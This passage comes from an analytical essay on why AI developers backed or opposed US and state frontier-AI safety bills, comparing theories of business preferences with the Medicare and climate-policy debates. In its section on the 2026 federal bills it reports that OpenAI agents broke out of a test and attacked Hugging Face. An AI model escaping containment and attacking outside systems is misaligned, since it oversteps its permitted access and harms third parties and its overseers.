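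The argument is weaker for the disasters SB 1047 addressed, because punishing the user afterwards may achieve little. Terrorists who expect to die do not fear a lawsuit, and they could not pay for the damage from a mass-casualty attack. Making the developer liable helps only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling a $100 billion disaster. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If the developer could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt, its expected liability is only $10 million a year, so it has no financial reason to spend more than $10 million a year to remove the risk.

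The "deterrence model" that Anthropic proposed as an alternative in July 2024 has the same limit. As Lovely describes it, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice and that shortfall materially contributed. This gives a developer some reason to be careful, but not enough if the damage could exceed everything it owns.

Opponents could answer that such disasters were imaginary. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), trade groups and think tanks pointed out that nobody had yet used a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build on) to cause mass casualties. That was true, but the bill covered only models trained with more computing power than any then known, so the safety record of existing models was weak evidence. Still, a legislature cannot act on every imaginable harm. The point about compensation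 shows why enforcement before a disaster could be worthwhile if the disaster is plausible, but not that the disaster is plausible. People who disagreed about that could reasonably disagree about the bill.

A stronger reply is that only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can test a model before release. Customers who use a model over the internet cannot study it with its safeguards turned off. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model much more thoroughly, but only after publication, when nobody can recall the copies. For any testing to happen before release, the law has to put some duty on the developer. This defeats the claim that government should regulate only uses, though someone could accept mandatory testing and still oppose a ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks.

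AB 3211 also fits this claim badly, because it would have required developers to attach provenance data to images regardless of how people used them. A company that wanted the state to regulate only uses should have opposed the bill. The argument about uses therefore can't explain why OpenAI endorsed it, though the endorsement did not contradict the company's letter on SB 1047, which rested on the division between federal and state government.

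### Immature tests and voluntary promises

Yew and Judge noted that companies' voluntary testing conflicts with their case against binding rules, and Meta's point about missing benchmarks has the same problem. The Markup reports that the major developers had signed testing and safety commitments with the White House and at international meetings. OpenAI cited the White House commitments in its letter as a sign of federal progress, and the California Chamber of Commerce also cited them in arguing against the bill.

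A company could reply that a law is harder to revise than a promise, but SB 1047 did not prescribe particular tests. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* stresses that developers would have designed the details of their own safety plans. The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause harm with "reasonable care", an easier standard to meet, according to Sherwood News.

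The Brookings article adds that developers already had to take reasonable care under tort law, which lets victims sue for negligence. That makes the bill look less burdensome, but it also leaves less for the bill to add beyond audits, published plans and penalties. Developers would still have had to guess what a court would later consider reasonable. The companies' promises therefore answer the objection that testing was impossible, but not that the state would enforce testing badly.

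Wiener wanted a law for a different reason. He told legislators that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what pressure for profit they would face. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supported SB 1047, said that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval, and that the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it. This is one person's allegation, but it shows how a promise can fail even if the managers who made it were sincere.

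### Publishing model weights

Supporters of open release argue that it makes models safer because outsiders can find and fix flaws. The AI Alliance warned that liability for everything others did with a model would make publishing it unviable. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* describes the same worry among critics of the California bill.

The AI Alliance asked the state to limit developers' duties to models they controlled. Legislators did so for the shutdown requirement but not for the risk assessment before release. Meta was right that no developer can foresee every modification. Supporters of the bill could answer that a developer who can't withdraw a model after release has more reason to consider its risks beforehand. Which argument matters more depends on how dangerous the model is, and neither side could reliably measure that for models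 that did not yet exist.

### National security and competition with China

Wiener agreed that a strong federal law would be better, but he doubted that Congress would pass one, and the Republican Party had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. His argument is a good answer to anyone who wanted regulation soon, since the practical choice in 2024 was between a state law and no law. It does not refute OpenAI's claim that federal agencies would regulate better.

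OpenAI's support for federal regulation did not commit it to much at the time. Its letter named three federal bills it had endorsed. One gave congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another widened access to AI research resources, and the third funded AI education. As OpenAI described them, none put duties on developers comparable to SB 1047's.

OpenAI and Google warned that the bill would damage California's AI industry. OpenAI quoted Lofgren's concern that companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from the state. Incorporating elsewhere would not have exempted them, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. Withholding models was a more realistic threat. Lofgren noted in her letter that Meta had recently decided not to release some advanced models in Europe (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

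OpenAI also argued that the United States needed to keep its lead over China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that such leads fade too quickly to justify giving up safety rules, and cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. But someone who accepts these figures and thinks even a brief lead could be decisive might conclude instead that a country only slightly ahead can't risk any delay.

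### Opponents outside the companies

It would be easier to believe that companies meant their arguments if people with nothing to gain also made them, but some of the best-known academic critics of the bill had commercial interests in AI. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill, had recently invested in a start-up run by one of these critics, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. Ion Stoica of Berkeley, who warned that Chinese open models would overtake American ones, had co-founded Databricks, which publishes its own models.

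Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, is a better example. He complained in the Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) that the August amendments appeased a couple of leading AI companies but did little for universities and open-source developers. A critic repeating the large companies' arguments would probably not have said that. The non-profit research group EleutherAI also asked for changes to protect open-source work, in a joint letter with Mozilla and Hugging Face (2024), though Hugging Face had a commercial interest because it hosts open models.

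Other researchers disagreed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, as did employees at several leading developers, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Because thoughtful people took both sides, it is believable that companies opposed the bill sincerely, but this doesn't show that any given company did. The employees' letter also makes it less clear whose beliefs count as a company's, since the people with the authority to set its position may disagree with its safety researchers.

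### The companies' proposals in 2026

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five developers. Its summary shows which of the 2024 objections still shaped what companies asked for.

| Objection from 2024 | OpenAI in 2026 | Google in 2026 | Meta in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses, not models | Every state law should require a safety framework, incident reports and independent audits from developers | Developers should certify significantly more capable models before release | Opposes review before release, but would give the government partly trained models |
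| Testing is immature | Wants a stronger federal testing centre; does not address whether it could stop a release | Auditors should first check whether a company followed its own process | Does not mention outside audits |
| National security is a federal matter | Still reserves it, and highly technical review, for the federal government | Appears to defer to the federal government | Discusses only cooperation with the US government |

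OpenAI changed its position on state law the most. In 2024 it argued that the federal government should shape and implement frontier regulation. By 2026 it wanted states to require audits under a plan it called "reverse federalism", in which state laws lead towards a national standard. It kept the narrower claim about national security.

Google accepted duties on developers but would limit what outsiders could decide. A company would certify its own model to a government-supervised body funded by industry, and the government would have no general power to block the release. Having auditors start with a company's process makes sense while tests are immature, but it is also convenient for the company because the company writes the process.

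Meta kept more of its 2024 position, arguing that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. But by offering to share partly trained models and technical staff with the government, Meta conceded that officials may need to examine a model before anyone uses it.

Anthropic moved furthest towards strict regulation. In 2024 it had asked California to give up most enforcement before harm occurred, and in 2026 it proposed an agency that could block the release of a model posing a significant risk of catastrophe. It would accept federal preemption only if the national law at least matched its own proposed standards. (The Microsoft document in the comparison dates from 2023, so it can't show a change. In it the company proposed licensing models, which makes its neutrality on SB 1047 a little surprising, though it did prefer a national law.)

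Models were far more capable in 2026, so a change of position is not evidence of insincerity. But these public statements of principle are easy to make, and they do not commit a company to supporting any particular bill.

### When belief and interest agree

People tend to believe arguments that favour their employer, and companies tend to hire people who already share their outlook. Meta built much of its AI work on open release, so its managers could sincerely think open release is safe. Lovely reports that Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, told Vox in 2023 that corporate incentives were "horrendously warped, including ours". A firm can also sincerely want a law because it profits from that law, as the employers in Swenson's account of Social Security could have wanted a payroll tax that burdened their competitors.

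A financial motive doesn't show that a company is insincere. Better evidence would be a company that finds new reasons to oppose a bill whenever legislators address its old ones. In June 2024 the Chamber of Commerce complained about criminal liability, the shutdown rule and an exemption that developers had to claim before training. Legislators removed the exemption and narrowed the shutdown rule, and in August they dropped the perjury penalty. The Chamber then told them that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill, which suggests that those complaints had not been decisive. But the Chamber had not simply invented a new reason. In June it had also objected to regulating the technology instead of its risky applications, and no amendment had addressed that objection.

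SB 53 was much less demanding than SB 1047, and late amendments cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly. The Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, opposed SB 53 unless it was amended. Their objections evidently depended on what was in the bill, as sincere objections should, but a group that cared only about costs would also have softened its position.

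OpenAI objected to state regulation in 2024, saying it preferred federal law. By 2026 it was asking every state to require audits, safety frameworks and incident reports. If it opposed a federal bill with the same requirements, or backed one that overrode state laws without replacing them, its 2024 objection would look like a pretext.

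## Where the explanations predict different things

Most of the five explanations predict the pattern of 2024, so it gives little help in choosing between them. A company that wanted to burden its competitors could have backed AB 3211, which covered small AI providers, and opposed SB 1047, which did not cover small developers. A company that disliked outside auditors could have taken the same positions, since only SB 1047 required them. Companies could also have backed narrow laws as concessions, or because the laws were too popular to fight. Or they could have believed the reasons they gave in their letters.

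An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose a reader finds sincere agreement and preemptive accommodation equally plausible, and the 2024 pattern would have an 80 percent chance under either (the numbers here are invented). Seeing the pattern leaves the odds at one to one. Now suppose a company drops its support for a modest law soon after a stricter bill fails. If this had a 60 percent chance under accommodation and a 10 percent chance under sincere agreement, the odds become six to one for accommodation.

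### Six observations

The table shows what each explanation predicts about a company's support for a law. The column on timing and attention combines research on early and late strategy with Culpepper's argument about public attention, because knowing when a firm enters a debate does little to help predict which side it will take.

| Observation | Raising rivals' costs | Regulatory capture | Preemptive accommodation | Timing and attention | Sincere agreement |
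|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a size threshold that exempts small developers | Large developers like the rule less and ask for a lower threshold or none | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | The company accepts a threshold that matches where it says the danger lies |
| When support appears | When the firm can comply more cheaply than its rivals, with or without a threat | When the text gives the industry more control | After a strict law becomes likely, but before its supporters have organised | Soon after public attention rises | When evidence about the harm or the remedy changes |
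| What happens when the threat recedes | Support lasts as long as the cost advantage | No prediction | Support fades | Support fades only if public attention does | Support continues |
| Which firms differ | Those with low compliance costs and those with high ones | Those that shaped the rule and those that did not | Those with more to lose from the strict law concede more | Those with well-known consumer products move first | Those with different beliefs, even if their costs are alike |
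| What the firm asks in return | Duties that also bind its rivals | Control over standards, testing or enforcement | An end to the stricter bill, or federal preemption of state bills | Changes to details that few voters follow | Only changes that answer its stated objections |
| Whether it says the same in public, in private and through its trade association | Yes, though its association may be divided | No, it asks for more in private | No, it would privately prefer no law and may let its association fight on | No, it leaves the opposition to its association | Yes, unless other members outvote it |

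Capture theory does not predict where a threshold will be set, because an industry might want a low one to keep competitors out or a high one to escape a hostile agency. It also does not predict what happens when a threat recedes, since firms might defend a rule they control or try to weaken it further. The accommodation model cannot represent a threshold because it assumes that all firms are identical.

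Raising rivals' costs and sincere agreement are hard to separate in two of the rows. Both predict that a company will keep supporting a law after the threat ends and will say much the same thing everywhere, because a company that profits from a law wants it even without political pressure. The threshold is a better test, because a developer that wants to burden a start-up with a small model has a reason to demand audits of it, while a developer that cares about catastrophe has little reason to.

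The accommodation and public-attention explanations both predict that companies' support can fade. Telling them apart would require a case in which a strict bill fails while voters stay worried, or one in which voters lose interest while the bill is still advancing.

The last row may be the most revealing, but testing it requires private records, which companies seldom release. Trade association letters are a poor substitute because some associations give more votes to members that contribute more money, and others have boards that choose their own members.

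### The dispute over Medicare

More private records are available for historical cases, and political scientists have used them to argue about whether American business wanted Medicare, the health insurance programme for people over 65 that Congress passed in 1965. Hacker and Pierson gave the name "problem of preferences" to the difficulty of telling what business groups really want.

*The "Problem of Preferences"* (Broockman 2012) lists four reasons a group might misstate what it wants. It may back the least bad law that can pass, offer support to get into the negotiations, or accept a larger law now to prevent an even larger one later. It may also withhold support for a law it likes to try to win concessions.

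To detect this, he compared what business groups said before and after the November 1964 election. The Democrats won so heavily that their newcomers held nearly one in six seats in the House of Representatives, and some form of Medicare became almost certain. If the groups' statements changed within months, politics was the likely reason, because the election did not change what the programme would cost employers.

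The US Chamber of Commerce's statements on medical care for retired people changed. In January 1964 Karl Schlotterbeck of the Chamber told Congress that "we do not need social security medicine". In May 1965 he agreed that some retired people had trouble paying for care, and argued that higher cash benefits would be the best remedy.

In September 1964, the National Association of Manufacturers told its field staff to get as many businesses as possible to contact Congress against Medicare. At a meeting three weeks after the election, it urged members to back voluntary government insurance, an alternative proposed by John Byrnes, the senior Republican on the House committee handling the bill. Its recorded reasoning was that members could then "at least" argue for separate financing if Medicare was inevitable. It also kept asking them to oppose Medicare.

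In February 1965 M. E. Feary, who supervised employee benefits at the association, wrote to Byrnes that he thought industry could strongly support five features of the plan. Peter Swenson, who had argued that large employers benefited from Social Security, cited this letter in 2006 as a sign that business interests had shifted. Broockman replies that Feary was comparing the plan with the administration's bill, not with having no programme, so the letter doesn't show that industry wanted either one.

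Byrnes's reaction supports this reading. Wilbur Mills, the committee's chairman, unexpectedly added Byrnes's plan to the administration's bill instead of choosing between them, and people in the room described Byrnes as "stunned". A sincere supporter would presumably have been pleased. The plan, which was meant to limit the programme, enlarged it by becoming the part of Medicare that covers doctors' services.

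Broockman also compared what Mills told different audiences. Mills rarely mentioned Medicare to business groups and did not claim credit for it to them even after it passed, but defended his record on it to the elderly. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the "elderly" audiences were a Kiwanis convention and a Lions Club, both general service clubs.

Swenson (2018) replies in *Misrepresented Interests* that business was deeply divided, that the national associations did not represent it, and that many large companies had sound economic reasons to want Medicare. A company that paid for its retired workers' health insurance could save money if the government paid part of the cost. Swenson cites a July 1964 memo in which the United Auto Workers union estimated what the three big American carmakers would save. He also cites a 1967 interview in which Byrnes recalled hearing from a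 corporate source that business might be better off in the long run. He concludes that companies' support was "genuine, not strategic".

Swenson also objected that employers could not have been trying to prevent a worse reform, because Congress was not considering one. For Broockman, the worse reform was the administration's own bill. But whether Byrnes's plan was milder than that bill depends on what an employer disliked. Byrnes's plan was voluntary and separate from Social Security, which Feary counted in its favour. Swenson (2019) points out in *Health Care Business and Historiographical Exchange* that it also covered drugs, outpatient care and nursing homes, which the administration's bill did not, and that it drew on general revenue. Employers might have preferred it if they feared a higher payroll tax more than a large government programme.

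Before that reply, Broockman (2019), in *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, had challenged Swenson's evidence on the companies themselves. Byrnes was probably talking about General Motors alone, and he reported only that "maybe" it might come out better. General Motors could also have played down its dislike of Medicare so that Byrnes would concentrate on bills it feared more. Swenson had noted that 37 state manufacturers' associations signed a joint statement in 1965 without objecting to Medicare's core provisions. Broockman found that one of them, from Illinois, had called Medicare "socialistic legislation" the year before. This shows that a group could sign the statement without liking the programme, though it doesn't show what the other 36 thought.

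Surveys did not settle the matter. The manufacturers' association polled its members in January 1965, and Broockman first read the result as almost unanimous opposition to Medicare. Swenson called the association's report ambiguous because it put opposition at 36 percent and left out the number in favour. He thought up to a third might have favoured Medicare, based on another survey that Broockman cited.

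Broockman has the stronger case on the associations, because within months the associations went from campaigning against any programme to negotiating over its form, and they gave a political reason in their own records. Swenson's best evidence is about large companies that the associations may not have represented, so Broockman and Swenson could both be right about the groups they studied. But an estimate of savings shows only that a company could have gained from Medicare. Its managers may not have wanted Medicare or done anything to help it pass.

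Swenson calls facts about economic interests an "indispensable complement" to other evidence, not a replacement for it. In his earlier research on Sweden, he writes, he could be confident that employers did not oppose social insurance, but only because their confederation let him read its confidential minutes, its letters and a former chief executive's diaries. Nobody outside the AI companies has comparable records for the 2024 bills.

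### Economic interest and political climate

Broockman's method can mislead if a company always wanted a law but kept quiet until an election made it safe to say so. The company would wrongly appear to have changed its mind because of politics. The political scientists Irja Vormedal and Jonas Meckling allow for this possibility by considering both a firm's economic interest and the political climate.

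| | Political climate against reform | Political climate in favour of reform |
|---|---|---|
| Firm would lose from the reform | Opposes it | Supports it strategically |
| Firm would gain from the reform | May stay out of the debate | Supports it sincerely |

A firm that would gain from a law may stay silent because speaking up could hurt it and would probably achieve nothing. If the political climate then improves, that firm moves from silence to support, while a firm that would lose from the law moves from opposition to support. A company's earlier behavior therefore helps show which kind of firm it is. The manufacturers' association had fought Medicare for years, so it does not fit the first kind.

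Vormedal and Meckling argue that three kinds of political pressure produce strategic support: a regulatory threat, activist campaigns, and the risk of being left behind as other firms change sides. Sincere support appears when what is profitable changes. A new technology can cause this, as can an earlier law if firms invest in complying with it or learn that it suits them. Strategic support should be easier to reverse than sincere support because it depends on political pressure.

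They tested these ideas on US climate policy from the mid-1990s to 2020, looking at electric utilities, oil and gas companies, and carmakers. In the 1990s, all three industries opposed climate regulation almost unanimously. By 2009, when the House passed the cap-and-trade bill that Kennard studied, they had split.

American Electric Power generated 84 percent of its electricity from coal, and Duke Energy nearly 70 percent, so a price on carbon threatened both. Yet both supported cap-and-trade, as did the oil companies Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips. Most companies in this group joined Alcoa in the coalition that drafted the model for the bill. The companies' support depended on receiving free emission permits, which would let them recover most of their estimated costs, and they opposed any plan to auction the permits. Companies in this group also stayed in industry associations that worked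 privately against the legislation.

These companies had good reason to expect something worse if they refused. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases came under existing air pollution law, and the Environmental Protection Agency said it would regulate them if Congress did not. States were also writing their own rules. Duke's chief executive, Jim Rogers, compared climate policy to a parade and said a company could "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours".

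Exelon had different reasons to support the bill. More than 90 percent of its electricity came from nuclear plants, and analysts expected the bill to bring it a net gain of 36 percent of its operating income. For Pacific Gas & Electric, which had no coal plants, the expected gain was 8 percent. Both companies left the US Chamber of Commerce over its opposition to climate regulation. High-emitting companies and low-carbon utilities publicly backed the same policy, but they differed in what they stood to gain, what they asked for and which associations they were willing to belong to.

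Later events support the distinction, though not perfectly. In 2014 the Obama administration proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would have cut power-plant emissions by 32 percent from their 2005 level by 2030. American Electric Power, still about 70 percent coal, opposed it as "too much too soon". Its opposition doesn't show what it would have done if the threat of regulation had receded, because the plan was the kind of regulation it had hoped to avoid. Some other coal-heavy utilities supported the plan.

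A better test came when the Trump administration replaced the plan with a rule that set no emissions target. Nine utilities challenged the replacement in court, even though federal pressure had eased. Several utilities that backed the plan had moved away from coal over the previous decade. Dominion, for example, cut coal from 47.5 percent of its generation in 2006 to 15 percent in 2017. This fits the framework's prediction that sincere supporters, whose costs have fallen, will keep supporting regulation after the threat has passed.

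General Motors behaved more strategically. It sided with the Trump administration when California sued to keep stricter fuel-economy standards, then changed sides within weeks of Trump losing the 2020 election, although its cars had not become more efficient in that time.

ExxonMobil was harder to classify. In 2018 it helped found a group that promoted a carbon tax, when the White House was not threatening one. A moderate tax would have hurt coal more than natural gas, and Exxon's gas production was growing, so the company could have expected to take business from coal. But it also faced lawsuits and attacks from activists over its record on climate change. Vormedal and Meckling conclude that its motives may have been mixed.

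### Finding a firm's interest

This method's weakness is that the analyst has to know a firm's interest independently of its position. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because an analyst who takes a company's support for a law as proof that it would gain from the law will find every supporter sincere. The climate study could avoid this problem because a utility's dependence on coal was measurable. Its fuel mix was public, engineers could estimate what a carbon price would cost it, and the company could not change that estimate by stating a different position in its letter.

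A firm's fuel mix did not determine how it would fare under a particular bill. If Congress had given American Electric Power more free permits than it needed, the company could have profited from the law despite its coal plants, and its support would have been sincere. Vormedal and Meckling judged the company's interest from its reliance on coal, and they read its demand for free permits as a further sign that its support was strategic. A company also has interests beyond the law in question. Hyundai and Nissan had some of the most efficient fleets, so stricter standards should have suited them, but they sided with the Trump administration. Vormedal and Meckling suggest that the two carmakers feared trade sanctions on imported cars.

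The framework also treats support as sincere only when it matches the company's economic interest, so a manager who backed a costly safety law out of conviction would count as a strategic supporter. That may rarely matter for coal companies, but it matters for AI developers that say they were founded to make the technology safe. Checking whether such a company still supports the law after the threat recedes, and whether it says the same thing in private, would help distinguish conviction from strategy.

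AI companies have no public equivalent of a utility's coal share. The cost of a frontier rule depends on how often a developer trains large models, what its safety staff already do, how long an audit would delay a release and how a court might assign liability. Outsiders know little of this, though companies know some of it. Researchers can record a few relevant facts before a bill appears, such as whether a developer publishes its model weights, runs a social platform or attaches provenance data. These facts give only a rough estimate of what a law would cost, but they don't depend on what the company later says about the law.

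## Whether company positions move with the threat of regulation

Outsiders cannot see what a frontier-model rule would cost a developer, but they can see what happened shortly before the developer changed its position. If the threat of regulation had changed, that suggests preemptive accommodation. If a bill's text had changed, that suggests the developer was responding to compliance costs. If new evidence had appeared about the dangers or the remedies, that suggests sincere agreement.

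Six changes of position since Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 are clear enough to compare.

| Change of position | Threat beforehand | Text beforehand | Evidence beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic endorses SB 53, California's next frontier bill (2025) | Lower than before the veto | Much weaker than SB 1047 | Gradual progress in AI |
| OpenAI comes to support the RAISE Act, New York's frontier law | Mixed, as federal officials attacked state laws | Weakened to resemble SB 53 | Gradual progress in AI |
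| OpenAI asks for mandatory outside audits (by 15 July 2026) | Rising, with talk of government approval for new models | New federal draft in June | More capable models |
| OpenAI calls for binding national rules and endorses four California bills (9 September 2026) | Much higher | Federal bill revised in July, California bills final | A major security breach and a more capable model |
| Six companies sign a voluntary White House accord (29 September 2026) | High, with elections five weeks away | New and not binding | The breach and other incidents |
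| OpenAI backs ways to restrict or shut down dangerous systems (4 November 2026) | Higher after the elections | No new federal text | No obvious change that week |

The veto of SB 1047 lowered the threat of regulation in California, but it is a weak test of whether companies withdraw support when the threat falls, because no large developer had endorsed the bill.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Senator Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept SB 1047's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but required much less of developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. Wiener dropped the annual outside audit, the shutdown requirement and the ban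 on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so developers no longer risked having the bill keep their main product off the market.

Anthropic endorsed the bill and OpenAI opposed it. Meta waited until the legislature had passed it, then called it a step in the right direction. Google and Microsoft seem to have left the subject to their trade associations.

The proposed law's text changed before Anthropic's position did, at a time when the threat of regulation was lower than in 2024, so fear of a stricter law doesn't explain the shift well. The change in text doesn't show that Anthropic shifted to save money, either. SB 53 did roughly what Anthropic had asked of SB 1047 in July 2024, so the company would have preferred it whether it sincerely objected to SB 1047's enforcement or only wanted to save money.

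OpenAI later changed its position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), listed SB 53 among the laws that the company "has supported", but OpenAI supported the bill only after it passed. By then the company had to comply anyway, and it may also have found compliance easier than it expected, as Xcel did with Colorado's renewable-energy standard.

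New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It now requires safety disclosures and incident reports, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

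The text of New York's law also softened before OpenAI supported it. A company that already publishes a safety framework for California can publish much the same one for New York, so the second law adds little cost. Rebecca Kern, a journalist, told Broadband Breakfast that OpenAI and Anthropic also helped shape the legislation before it passed. Because of that involvement, she expects less industry resistance to federal bills modelled on such laws. Regulatory capture theory predicts that support would appear at this point, but that doesn't show that the changes harmed the public.

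### A test of falling threat

The months after Hochul signed the RAISE Act are the closest thing to a test of whether support fades when the threat of regulation does. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the federal campaign against state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law after xAI and the Justice Department sued.

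OpenAI went on to support an Illinois law that added independent audits, although a company that supported state frontier rules only out of fear could have backed away from them that spring. This is weak evidence against preemptive accommodation, because the threat of regulation may not have fallen as far as the federal moves suggest. None of those moves was a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argued that the president had no power to cancel state laws. Congress does have that power, but in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

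### Support for audits before the breach

In early June 2026, developers began to face the prospect of stricter federal control. The White House issued an executive order asking for early access to AI models. The next day, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman met members of Congress to oppose proposals to require government approval before developers release a model, according to CBS News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman meets with lawmakers* (2026). On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

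In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote on 15 July that federal law should require companies developing the most capable systems to undergo independent audits, report incidents, maintain strong security and protect whistleblowers. He called Obernolte and Trahan's work "a productive step forward".

Between 11 and 13 July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. By its own account, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It had already asked for mandatory audits by then, so the breach cannot explain the request.

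Fear of a stricter law might explain it. Developers can accept audits more easily than a government veto over each release, and OpenAI accepted audits while the veto was still a proposal, when a concession should work best. In the same essay, Lehane warned states against "policy creep" and against taking on highly technical reviews, which resembles the strategy Paster called containment. But OpenAI's models had also improved a great deal since 2024, so a company sincerely worried about them would have had more reason to want outside checks.

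### The breach as a political event

OpenAI's disclosure came in a week when Obernolte and Trahan were ready to introduce the FRONTIER Act. On 23 July a White House official said that Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the incident, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The same day, lawmakers proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. Obernolte and Trahan also introduced their bill that day, with four other House members.

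One of the four, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the breach in the sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The sponsors had spent seven weeks revising the June draft, according to *What They're Saying* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan), so they had not written the bill in response to the breach. But the breach made the bill more prominent and probably improved its chances.

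The bill sorts developers into three tiers, as set out in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
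| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over 36 months | Give a licensed outside organisation continuing access to assess whether risk controls are adequate |

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a developer that ignored it could owe $10 million per violation per day, or $450 million for one violation over the full period. The maximum penalty for breaking the audit and reporting rules would be $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a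 first violation would have been $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of computing power.

More lenient wording therefore can't explain why OpenAI was friendlier to this bill than to SB 1047. The federal bill does offer developers two things in return. It would override state laws on the same subjects, and it would make the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. A developer worried about improvised orders from the White House might value that limit.

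OpenAI also did not endorse the whole bill. When Altman visited Washington on 29 July, he told reporters he was "certainly" supportive of federal legislation but had not discussed specific proposals, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*. The statements of praise that Trahan's office had collected the day before came from research and advocacy groups, not AI developers. OpenAI did back the bill's central idea of independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But it had asked for audits before the bill existed in that form, so its support was less of a concession than the headline suggests.

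### OpenAI's call for binding rules

OpenAI went further on 9 September, when Lehane wrote that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. He wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, and companies to notify anyone whose protected systems a model had broken into without authorisation. That duty would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

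In the essay, he attributed the change to evidence, citing the abilities of Astra, OpenAI's newest model, and early signs that AI was speeding up AI research. He wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the California bills it now supported, and had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". A sincere company would change its position in response to such evidence. It would also know about a dangerous model before anyone else, so a change that looks early or unprompted from outside could still be a response to evidence.

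The threat of regulation had risen just as quickly. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill and that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning one to ban the development of superintelligence. Senator Josh Hawley was preparing an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. House Democrats wanted an AI committee with subpoena power if they won the November elections. On the day of Lehane's essay, OpenAI emailed congressional offices to urge Congress to pass "foundational" safety legislation.

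The text of the main federal bill and public attention had also changed. Because all of these changed within about two months, every explanation would predict roughly the position OpenAI took in September, so the episode can't be used to choose between them.

The four California bills are more informative, because OpenAI chose which ones to endorse and when. Judging by the descriptions that Lehane and LaCasse give, they placed their duties on different groups:

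- **SB 813** has the state designate independent organisations to assess the risks of frontier models.
- **AB 1405** sets up a register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence, and bars unregistered auditors from selling the audits it covers.
- **AB 1864** requires companies that make synthetic DNA, or equipment for making it, to follow federal screening standards.
- **SB 1119** requires age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers.

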